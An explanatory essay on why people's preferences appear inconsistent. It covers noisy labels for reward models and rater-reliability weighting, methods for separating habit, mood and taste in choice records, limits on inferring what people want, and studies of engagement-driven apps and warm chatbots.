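Developers can easily overlook unstable labels. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels randomly reversed. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse replies shrank much faster, falling by half when about 16% of the labels were reversed. As more labels were reversed, the scores also depended more on the length of a reply.

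Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of what the model learned, while reversing those with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Reversing labels overstates the harm from indecisive annotators, because someone who picks at random on close pairs would still get about half of them right.

One remedy is to estimate how reliable each rater is and give the unreliable ones less influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a true answer that nobody observes. They estimate the true answers from the votes, calculate how often each rater matches them, and then re-estimate the answers with more weight on raters who matched more often. They repeat these steps until the estimates settle.

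Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. If A and B are equally likely to be correct at the outset and the raters make independent errors, the first vote favors A by 9 to 1. The other two votes each favor B by 1.5 to 1, and together by 2.25 to 1. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A, even though most of the raters chose B.

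The program drops comparisons it classifies as ties. Among the rest, pairs on which reliable raters disagree count for less in training, though their weight never falls below one half. The approach improved 32 of 36 results across two datasets, two language models, three training methods and three benchmark scores. In one typical case, a model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

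Discounting works well when a question has a better answer and some raters miss it. An annotator who gives 91 points to a reply that only repeats the user's message is probably not reading, and that score should have little influence. But Huang and colleagues never asked anyone the same question twice, so their reliability score measures agreement with other people. One of the datasets doesn't identify its raters, so they treated everyone in the same position in the list of ratings as one person.

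A rater can agree with others without being consistent, and the reverse:

| Rater | Agreement with own earlier answers | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without reading | About what chance would produce | About what chance would produce |
| Always picks the longer reply | Almost complete | High if most people like long replies |
| Always prefers brief replies, unlike most people | Almost complete | Low |
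| Enjoys jokes except when upset | High only if the mood is the same | Depends on the mood |

A reliability score based on agreement with others penalizes the person who likes brief replies, even though that preference is stable. It could also reward a state that most raters share, such as the distress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about. A score based on test–retest agreement would treat the person who likes brief replies fairly, but it would penalize the person whose taste for jokes depends on mood and give a perfect score to the one who always picks the longer reply. In the kidney study, too, the people with the most stable answers tended to consider fewer features of the patients.

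Ghafouri and colleagues applied such filtering to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When they kept only the more consistent half of the raters and drew panels of five, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests, by their main count. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter.

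However, this measure of consistency didn't use repeated items. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread across random sets of requests that the person had rated. A theme can include both mild and severe requests, which a careful rater would score far apart. Someone who gives nearly everything in a theme 100 points would look both consistent and strict. Small panels are also inherently unstable. The paper's appendix counts 17 flipped verdicts with panels from the more consistent half and 11 with those from the less consistent half.

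Other evidence from PluriHarms is closer to a retest, because raters scored pairs of requests that differed only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Raters' age, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency within themes. That inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, so a single reliability score for each rater would miss most of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would produce better reward models.

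Filtering out comparisons can delete information too. In one dataset, Huang and colleagues' method raised the share of comparisons discarded as ties from 12% to 29%, which removed about 1,750 more comparisons from training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 673 judgments in which participants preferred one reply, but after the retest it used only the 291 clear preferences in its model. A weak preference that recurs 59% of the time is a poor guide to which reply is better, but it suggests that the two replies are close. A model trained only on strong preferences has no examples of close pairs to learn from.

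### State, difficulty or no preference

None of these studies measured how much instability comes from people's states. Keswani and colleagues mention attention and time of day as possible causes but didn't test either. Their participants' models became slightly less similar as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time accounted for less than 2% of the variation. This is some evidence against steady change over a couple of weeks, but little evidence about mood or tiredness, which can differ as much between two hours as between two weeks. The researchers also combined repeats from the same session with repeats from different days, so their results don't show which kind produced more changes.

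Of the factors measured, difficulty has the strongest link to inconsistency. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer 6% of the time on the easiest pair and 20% on the hardest, so up to 14 of those 20 percentage points are associated with harder trade-offs. In the retest of chatbot replies, people failed to repeat 26% of their strong preferences and 41% of their weak ones.

The share of reversals that comes from annotators having no preference is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues put 57% of the PRISM cases in that category, but those cases were 44 large discrepancies, not all judgments or even all reversals.

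These causes can also work together. Suppose a bad mood lowers the value of a joking reply by half a point. The annotator will still pick the joking reply if it normally beats a plain one by three points, but will switch to the plain one if the normal margin is only 0.2 points. Reversals would then be concentrated among the hardest comparisons, even though mood caused all of them.

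## Telling unrecorded state from noise

When two options are close, an annotator's choice may depend on mood or on chance. The totals alone can't show which, but the order of the choices sometimes can. If choices vary only by random noise around fixed scores, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, each choice is an independent draw and their order carries no information.

Suppose a person chooses between A and B twenty times and alternates strictly. The totals are ten and ten, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the person as indifferent. But the person switched at all 19 opportunities. Twenty fair coin flips would average 9.5 switches, and only about one such set in 524,000 would alternate strictly.

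Even when one option is more popular, every order of the same choices is equally likely if the chance of choosing A is fixed. A shuffle test therefore puts a person's choices in random order thousands of times and counts how often a shuffled record has at least as many switches as the real one. Ten As and ten Bs can come in 184,756 orders, and only two of them alternate strictly.

Weaker patterns take longer records to distinguish from noise. Someone who switches 60% of the time averages about 11 switches in 20 choices, and coin flips produce 12 or more about 18% of the time. In 200 choices, the same person averages 119 switches, which coin flips reach less than 1% of the time.

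An unrecorded state leaves a pattern in the order of choices only if it lasts from one choice to the next or depends on earlier choices. Suppose a person picks A 90% of the time in one mood and 10% of the time in another, and each mood occurs half the time. If the mood has a 90% chance of lasting until the next choice, the person will repeat the previous choice 76% of the time. If the mood at each choice is independent of the one before, the person will repeat 50% of the time, as with coin flips. Mood affects each choice just as much in the second case, but no shuffle test could detect it, however long the record.

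If a state lasts, a program can estimate it from the choices alone. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a common method, the hidden Markov model, which assumes that an animal moves between a few unseen states and follows a different decision rule in each. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, researchers fitted such a model to monkeys' decisions to pursue or reject opportunities. Simulations with two states reproduced one monkey's tendency to repeat the same decision, especially in runs of five or more, while a model with one state could not.

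### Averages that hide a pattern

Pooling data from many people can hide even a perfect pattern. Suppose half the people in a group always alternate between A and B, and the other half always repeat their first choice. The pooled data show 50% repeats and an average of 9.5 switches in twenty choices, the same as expected from coin flips, although nobody in the group chooses at random.

*Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* reports a similar result from simulations. McAlister's satiation model generated the choices, but simple models without memory predicted them better than it did. One of the best, the beta-binomial, gives each person a fixed chance of choosing a brand. The study concludes that variety seeking looks in aggregate like a "zero-order" process, in which the last choice doesn't affect the next. A company that only forecasts total sales may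 therefore lose little by ignoring satiation, but a music service needs to know when a particular listener wants a break from a song.

The spread in switches between people distinguishes the mixed group from coin flippers, even though the average does not. About 98% of coin flippers would make between 5 and 14 switches in twenty choices, whereas everyone in the mixed group makes either none or 19. A shuffle test on each person's own record would also detect the alternators, but not the repeaters, because twenty As in a row look the same after any shuffle. A person who always picks A may have a habit or may simply like A better.

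### Lasting tastes and the effect of past choices

Economists face the same question about shoppers who stay with one brand. They call the effect of one purchase on the next "state dependence", where the state is usually the brand the shopper bought last. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, use a distinction from the economist James Heckman. State dependence is structural if the last purchase affects the next one, and spurious if lasting differences in taste only make it look that way.

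In one hypothetical group of shoppers, half the people choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, and past choices have no effect. In a second group, everyone makes their first choice by coin flip and then repeats their last choice 82% of the time.

| | Different tastes, no effect of the past | Same tastes, strong effect of the past |
|---|---|---|
| Second choice repeats the first | 82% | 82% |
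| Third choice is B, after A and then B | 50% | 82% |

With only two choices from each person, no amount of data can distinguish the groups. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same tastes will find a habit in the first group, which has none. One who assumes that each person in the second group has a fixed taste will mistake the effect of past choices for differences in taste. A third choice from each person helps. In the first group, a person who chose A and then B is equally likely to be of either type, so the third choice is equally likely to be A or B. In the second group, most people who have just switched to B choose it again.

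Real shoppers probably have both lasting tastes and habits, which makes the two harder to separate. Levine and Seiler simulated two versions of a three-brand market in which shoppers bought the same brand as last time on about 65% of occasions. Shoppers in one version had strong favorites and no state dependence, while those in the other had weaker favorites and some state dependence.

### Margarine and orange juice

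To separate the two, a researcher needs something that makes people switch for a reason unrelated to their tastes. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, used temporary discounts. If a household that usually buys Tropicana orange juice tries Minute Maid because it is cheap that week, state dependence should make the household more likely to buy Minute Maid again after the price goes back up.

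One study covered 429 households that bought margarine and 355 that bought orange juice in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. After buying Minute Maid on discount, households chose it again 74% of the time, although it made up only 43% of purchases. Buying the brand once may have made them more likely to buy it again, but households that take up a Minute Maid discount probably like the brand more than most.

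The researchers therefore modeled both explanations at once:

value of a brand = household's liking for it + effect of its price + γ × (1 if it was the last brand bought, otherwise 0) + random term

Each household has its own values for liking, price sensitivity and γ. Earlier studies usually assumed that these values follow a single bell curve across households. But Shedd's margarine had both a group of enthusiasts and a group who found it much like other brands. A single bell curve would blur the two groups together, and the enthusiasts' loyalty might then inflate the estimate of γ. Dubé and colleagues instead combined five bell curves, and found that ten brought no improvement.

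They then shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. If γ only made up for badly modeled tastes, it should help just as much with the trips in the wrong order. The table shows how well each model fits, after a penalty for complexity. Higher numbers are better, and a one-point difference means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the better model.

| Model | Margarine | Orange juice |
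|---|---|---|
| No effect of the last purchase | −5575 | −4528 |
| Effect of the last purchase | −5501 | −4434 |
| Effect of the last purchase, shuffled trips | −5581 | −4503 |
| No effect of the last purchase, but its prices included | −5517 | −4389 |

For margarine, shuffling removed all the benefit of including the last purchase. The paper also gives a figure of −5551 for the unshuffled margarine model, which would make the benefit smaller but still leave that model well ahead of the shuffled one. For orange juice, about a quarter of the benefit remained after shuffling, so some of the benefit may reflect tastes the model didn't capture.

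The shuffle test shows that order matters, but it can't show that one purchase affects the next. For example, a relative who loves Tropicana might stay with a household for a month and cause a run of Tropicana purchases that ends when the visit does. Prices at the last purchase help separate the two explanations, because a discount can change what the household bought then without making the relative stay longer. If that purchase affects the next one, past prices should help predict today's choice, and they did. But as Dubé and colleagues note, past prices may also matter because they shape what people expect to pay later.

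If a visiting relative caused a run of purchases, the household should show little loyalty to a brand it bought only because it was cheap. In a second check, however, loyalty was about as strong after a discounted purchase of orange juice as after one at full price, and for margarine it was only slightly weaker after a discount.

Dubé and colleagues also considered whether shoppers repeat purchases to save the effort of searching. Store displays make other brands easier to find, but a display for another brand didn't noticeably weaken shoppers' loyalty to the orange juice they last bought. Loyalty should also fade as households gain experience with a brand if they are still learning about quality, but it didn't. For the median household, buying the same brand again was worth 28% of the average price for margarine and 21% for orange juice.

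Estimates of switching costs can shrink when a model lets people's tastes vary more freely. In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021) let each person have a separate fixed preference for each health plan on a subsidized insurance exchange. They inferred switching costs from how people responded to changes in the plans, and found much smaller costs than standard methods do.

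### Records that begin too late

Purchase records usually begin long after people start buying, so we don't know which brand a household was first loyal to. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, show that this can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records.

Suppose a household's record contains only purchases of A. To simplify the analysis, a researcher might drop the first purchase and treat the household's loyalty to A at that point as unrelated to its tastes. The model then overstates the effect of loyalty on the later purchases. If the researcher instead assumes that the household started with no loyalty, the model attributes the first purchase to a taste for A, so it overstates the effect of taste and understates the effect of loyalty.

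The first shortcut overstates the effect of past purchases and the second understates it, so the two give rough upper and lower bounds. If past purchases have no effect, both bounds should be near zero. For margarine, even the lower bound was above zero, and the corrected estimate suggests that Dubé and colleagues had underestimated loyalty by more than half.

The correction assumes that the household's buying had settled into a long-run pattern before the records began. If its tastes would make it loyal to A 80% of the time in the long run, the program assigns an 80% probability to its being loyal to A when the records begin. The assumption is plausible for margarine, which most households have bought for years, but less so for a newly released song. A music service has a similar problem whenever a new user has listened elsewhere for years.

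### Empty shelves and free upgrades

Discounts are an imperfect way to study brand switching because they often come with other promotion. If a discount coincides with the start of an advertising campaign, a shopper may keep buying the brand because of the ads. Levine and Seiler say the ideal experiment would randomly assign customers to switch brands. They approximated it with a natural experiment, the shortages of bottled water around 14 American hurricanes between 2006 and 2017.

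Shoppers stocked up before each storm, and many then had to buy unfamiliar brands. Among the 2,201 affected households in the main analysis, the share of brands a household hadn't bought in an earlier six-month period rose from about 20% to 30%. If buying an unfamiliar brand creates loyalty, some households should have kept buying it once the shops restocked.

Levine and Seiler compared each household's first purchase after the storm with its last purchase before it. Households normally bought the same brand as last time on about 66% of purchases. In the week of the storm, that rate was 7 percentage points below an estimate of what it would have been without the storm. Two to five weeks after the disruption began, the rate was 1 point above the estimate, a difference small enough to be chance. The households had apparently returned to their usual brands at once.

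The researchers also fitted a standard model to bottled-water data and found a clear effect of past purchases. In a simulated shortage of the same size, the model predicted that the rate would still be 4.6 points lower in the later weeks. The real data rule out a fall that large, but the model was fitted to a different and much smaller sample of 272 households, so the comparison isn't exact.

The researchers had no records of empty shelves, so they inferred the shortages from the jump in sales. Preparing for a storm is also an unusual state, in which people may choose water differently. But spending rose a week before people began to switch brands, and the brands they switched to were similar in price and popularity to their usual ones, which suggests that shortages were the main cause of the switching. Bottled water may also be less habit-forming than margarine, so the result doesn't rule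 out state dependence in other products. It does show that a standard model can indicate state dependence where a cleaner test does not.

*Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* (Sudhir and Yang, 2014) uses free upgrades at a car-rental company as a natural experiment. A customer who books a small car and receives a larger one experiences the larger car without having chosen it. If upgraded customers later book larger cars more often than similar customers who weren't upgraded, the experience of driving the larger car is a more likely explanation than their original taste. Sudhir and Yang found structural state dependence, but also that methods that ignore the upgrades may overstate it.

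### What choices alone cannot settle

Even when past consumption clearly matters, the data may not show why. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares habit with anticipation, where expecting to consume something tomorrow affects today's enjoyment.

Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday and Tuesday, and having it on both days gives them 2 extra units of pleasure. A habit model assigns the extra pleasure to Tuesday, because Monday's cup made the next one better. An anticipation model assigns it to Monday, when the person was looking forward to Tuesday's cup. The two-day total is the same, so a person who planned both days in advance would buy the same coffee under either model.

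Crawford and Polisson prove that any finite record of purchases, prices and interest rates that fits one model also fits the other. The proof assumes that people plan ahead perfectly and that past or future consumption matters for only a limited number of periods. It fails if habits build up in a stock that reflects all past consumption, as in Becker and Murphy's model, or if the researcher makes stronger assumptions about the shape of people's preferences. A surprise, such as an unexpected free cup of coffee, could also help to separate the explanations, because people can't look forward to it.

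People may also repeat a choice just to avoid thinking about it again. In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) had 24 people play a game in which they bought or declined imaginary properties, making 27,638 choices in total. The screen showed each property's value and the player's cash, which was all the information a player needed to decide. The cursor returned to the middle after every round, so switching choices took no extra movement.

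Yet the odds of buying were about 50% higher, on average, after a purchase than after a refusal. For a player who was otherwise evenly split, that would raise the chance of buying from 50% to 60%. Players took about 80 milliseconds longer to switch than to repeat a choice, which normally took 1.72 seconds. Khaw and Zorrilla suggest that players sometimes saved effort by repeating a choice. The pattern was clear in only about a third of individual players, and the researchers don't rule out real habits outside the laboratory. But their result shows that past choices can predict later ones without changing what people value.

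Some apparent preferences may also come from the form of the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise comparisons reflects lasting hidden differences, ties concealed by a forced choice, or both. If 60 of 100 people choose A, only 20 may prefer it, while the other 80 have no preference and split evenly. Letting people answer "no preference" would help reveal this.

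A more fundamental problem would remain even if a program could predict every choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's behavior as the combined result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior.

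Suppose a diner always orders salad after a pizza lunch. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|
| Salad after pizza | Picks the most wanted dish |
| Anything but salad after pizza | Picks the least wanted dish |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behavior if it is paired with the right planner. Recording more of the diner's state doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because their result already assumes that the observer knows what the person will do in every state, and a state can include the person's whole history.

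Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Assuming that the diner wants the opposite of everything they choose is about as simple as the reasonable explanation, and assuming that they always pick what they want can be simpler than a realistic account of human mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations, so this part of the argument holds only for reasonable languages. They conclude that learning what people want requires normative assumptions about people's goals or mistakes, which observation alone can't supply.

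Assumptions about mistakes also determine how much a program can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning which actions are best. If we know only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, we can learn from their behavior which action is best in each state, but not how the others rank. If we also assume that worse mistakes are rarer, as the Bradley–Terry model does, we can use the frequency of each mistake to help infer the rest of the ranking.

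### Inferring wants and mistakes together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that uses explicit assumptions of this kind. The program models many possible people, each with different tastes, beliefs and tendencies to give in to temptation, and calculates how well each would explain a series of choices.

Their simulated people walk around a small map looking for lunch. A reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a donut worth 10 is three steps away, and a vegetarian meal worth 16 is five steps away. At the start, the donut counts as 2.5 and the meal as 2.67, so the person sets out for the vegetarian café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts as 10 and the meal, now two steps away, counts as 5.3, so the person goes in.

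A person who foresees this might take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The detour is useful evidence because it would make little sense for someone who wanted a donut or wasn't tempted by one.

In one test, a person chose donuts twice and took a detour to the café once. A program that allowed only for random error concluded that the person preferred donuts. A program that also allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, though chance could explain so small a majority. Still, the example shows that the most frequent choice isn't always the best guess about what someone wants.

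Evans and colleagues' program is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the researchers chose in advance which mistakes a person could make. It excludes someone who deliberately does the opposite of what they want. It also excludes satiation, so it can't infer that the person enjoys donuts most but wanted a change the second time, when they went to the café. When the researchers asked people to rate explanations of a similar walk, the options included a wish for variety, but people found temptation more plausible.

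### A sequence of tests

A developer can still test whether reversals have an unrecorded cause, given some assumptions about how people choose. The early steps take little effort, and each later step helps answer a question the earlier ones leave open.

1. Repeat some questions, both within a session and on different days. If people give the same answer 90% of the time after an hour but only 70% after a week, something probably changed during the week. If agreement is 70% in both cases, the cause could be noise or a state that changes within the hour. It helps to disguise the repeats, since people who remember an answer may simply give it again.

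2. Keep the order and time of every choice, along with the other options and their prices. Without the alternatives, a change in the menu can look like a change in the person.

3. Shuffle each person's record, keeping each choice together with its options and prices. More switches than in the shuffled records suggest satiation. Fewer switches suggest a habit, a lasting mood, a gradual change of taste or saved effort. To combine results from many people, a developer can add up the squared differences, so that people who alternate don't cancel out people who repeat.

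4. Plot the chance of choosing an option again against the time since the last choice. If the choices are noise, the curve is flat. Satiation makes the chance low at first, then lets it recover. A habit makes it high at first, then lets it fall, but so does a lasting mood. The person also decides when to return, so short gaps may come mainly from people who like the option most.

5. Randomize exposure. A music service could play a song to a random half of its listeners and then see what both halves choose. The two halves should have similar moods and tastes on average, so a difference shows the effect of hearing the song. If half the listeners would normally choose it, a service would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

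6. Measure the suspected state before the choice. This is the only step that can reveal a mood that changes too quickly to affect the order. For hunger, an app could ask users how hungry they are before showing a menu. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, researchers measured how alert mice were as the animals sorted sounds or images, and found that alertness helped to predict changes in performance. A measured state may still be only a stand-in for the real cause, as the time of day was in the snack experiment.

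7. Score every explanation on choices that the model hasn't seen. A model with a different mood for every choice would fit any record perfectly and predict nothing. It is safer to hold out whole sessions than single choices, because neighboring choices may share a state. In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, researchers decided how many hidden states to give mice by repeatedly fitting models to about 80% of the sessions and testing them on the rest. New data also catch lucky guesses. If a developer tries 100 irrelevant states, about five will appear to matter at the usual 5% threshold, but each of those has only a 5% chance of passing the same test again.

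## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

A grocery app that ran all of these tests might find that one customer buys cookies after ten at night, but only when tired. It could then put cookies at the top of the screen on those evenings. Predicting the craving correctly doesn't show whether the customer would welcome this or would rather not see the cookies at all.

State-dependent preferences don't usually raise this problem, because they apply at different times. A cafeteria can serve the diner pizza at lunch and salad at dinner. In a self-control conflict, a person has competing preferences about the same moment. At breakfast the customer wants to eat no cookies that night, but at night the customer wants them. Even if the app records the hour and the customer's tiredness precisely, it has to go against one of these preferences.

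Projection bias is different, because someone who orders too much while hungry would be glad if the app corrected the order. Read and van Leeuwen could detect self-control conflicts in their experiment because they asked people twice about the same snack, but a purchase log contains only the choice made on the day.

### When longer use means less value

A party guest has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of an online platform that wants to please its users but observes only how long they stay.

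Each user in the model has two decision systems. The deliberate system weighs the value of staying against the value of doing something else. The impulsive system reacts to each item as it appears, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

Returns diminish within a session. An item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and after each item there is a chance q that the interest continues. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The chance that an item triggers the impulsive system is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average:

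items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value of a session = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

On average, the user watches 1 / (1 − q) items while interested and then another p / (1 − p) on impulse, each of which wastes W. Users know these averages and don't open the app if the net value would be negative. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
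|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Holding people's interest and making content moreish both lengthen the session from two items to five, but the first raises the session's value to 10 and the second lowers it to 1. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them. If it keeps making its content more moreish, its experiments will show steady gains until the user suddenly quits.

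Sessions can also become longer but less valuable to the user even when impulse plays no part. If a platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series, q might rise to 0.8 while v falls to 1.5. The user then watches five items instead of two, and the session is worth 2.5 instead of 4. But moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 3 to 4, the value of a session would increase from 4 to 5.

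The right design therefore depends on the content. Suppose a platform makes a fifth of its items break reminders, which have no value, trigger no impulse and leave the user's interest intact. When p is 0.75, the breaks shorten the average session from five items to four and raise its value from 1 to 2. When p is 0, they reduce its value from 4 to 3.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. With the moreish content in the table, a one-item session is worth 2 on average and a ten-item session is worth −1.5. With content that holds people's interest, longer sessions are always worth more. A platform could tell the two apart from a modest number of satisfaction ratings, even if it had too few to rank individual items.

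The model assumes that the deliberate system's preferences are the person's actual ones, but people who feel guilty about all leisure might be better off if they acted on their impulses more often. The model also can't represent habits, because it describes single sessions and yesterday's viewing has no effect on today's.

### The effort of steering a recommender

People can try to correct a recommender by skipping what they don't want to see again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener decides deliberately whether to start playing something, but impulse determines how long they listen. Because the singer keeps people listening longer, a service that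 maximizes listening time has an incentive to recommend the singer.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8. Refusing the singer gives up 8 now in return for 2 more on each later recommendation. If the service favors the singer by default because of how other people behave, refusing pays only when:

planning horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

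The horizon, measured in recommendations, must exceed 10 / 2 = 5 here. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10. Steering thus takes the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. Listeners who don't plan that far ahead accept the singer every time, so the service has no reason to change.

Steering is easier when the listener can do something slightly inconvenient that the service can observe, such as making an extra click to show disinterest. If the click lowers the listener's payoff by 1 and people listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The listener can then keep playing the singer some of the time, because the service learns from the click what it would have learned from a complete refusal.

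Shirali assumes that people know what each option is worth to them and that the service interprets their behavior correctly. Real services can misread a click or ignore it. The same listener may want the singer after work, so a service that applied the daytime request all evening would be wrong about the listener's state.

### Habit and self-control on smartphones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment to measure how much phone use people would rather avoid, run with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. An app on each person's Android phone recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

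The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants a bonus for using these apps less. For three weeks, they could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150. Separately, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, so people had to make them before the temptation arose.

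The bonus tested for habit formation. While it lasted, it reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The bonus group still spent 19 minutes less a day on the apps than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Since the group was no longer being paid to use the apps less, the remaining difference suggests that the habit had weakened.

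People predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. A rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense would have started cutting back early, to weaken the habit and make the bonus easier to earn. In those three weeks, people cut back only 12% as much as Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for someone who fully accounts for habit, and they may not have cut back at all.

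The time limits were a test for self-control conflict, because someone with only one preference about tonight's phone use would have no reason to pay for a tool that interrupts it. Nobody paid people to set limits, but 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use, and they kept using them into the final weeks. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks.

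Allcott and colleagues estimate that eliminating self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, in the long run. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because using the apps less today also weakens demand tomorrow. For example, if each minute cut directly led to another minute's reduction through a weaker habit, 22 minutes would become 44.

The long-run figure depends on the model's assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and suspect the tool alone would have had less effect. Still, if self-control problems account for about 31% of use, most use has other causes, and a phone that treated every evening of scrolling as a lapse would usually be wrong.

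Both the bonus and the limits brought people's use closer to what they called ideal and reduced self-reported signs of addiction. The bonus also helped people concentrate, but within a few weeks it had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### Liking and wanting a chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while liking it less. In trials with 3,534 British adults, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a friendly chatbot has this effect (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

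The researchers varied the warmth of a chatbot built on the open model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express emotions, claim personal experiences and show interest in a relationship with the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five settings, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

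The main trial enrolled 2,028 people, who talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm settings | Change over the four weeks |
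|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |

The warm chatbots led the cold ones in engagingness by 11 points in the first session and by 4 points in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19. About half of the narrowing therefore came from people tiring of the warmth, and half from people coming to appreciate the cold chatbots. The trial didn't include a break, so the decline in the warm chatbots' ratings could be satiation, which would reverse after a break, or novelty that had worn off for good.

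Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress" and use it as their main measure of wanting. It rose by about 2 points a week on average. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. But other measures also suggest growing attachment. People who had used a warm chatbot for a month were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, while a single session had no clear effect a month later.

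At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, although people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials. Overall, participants said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

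| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

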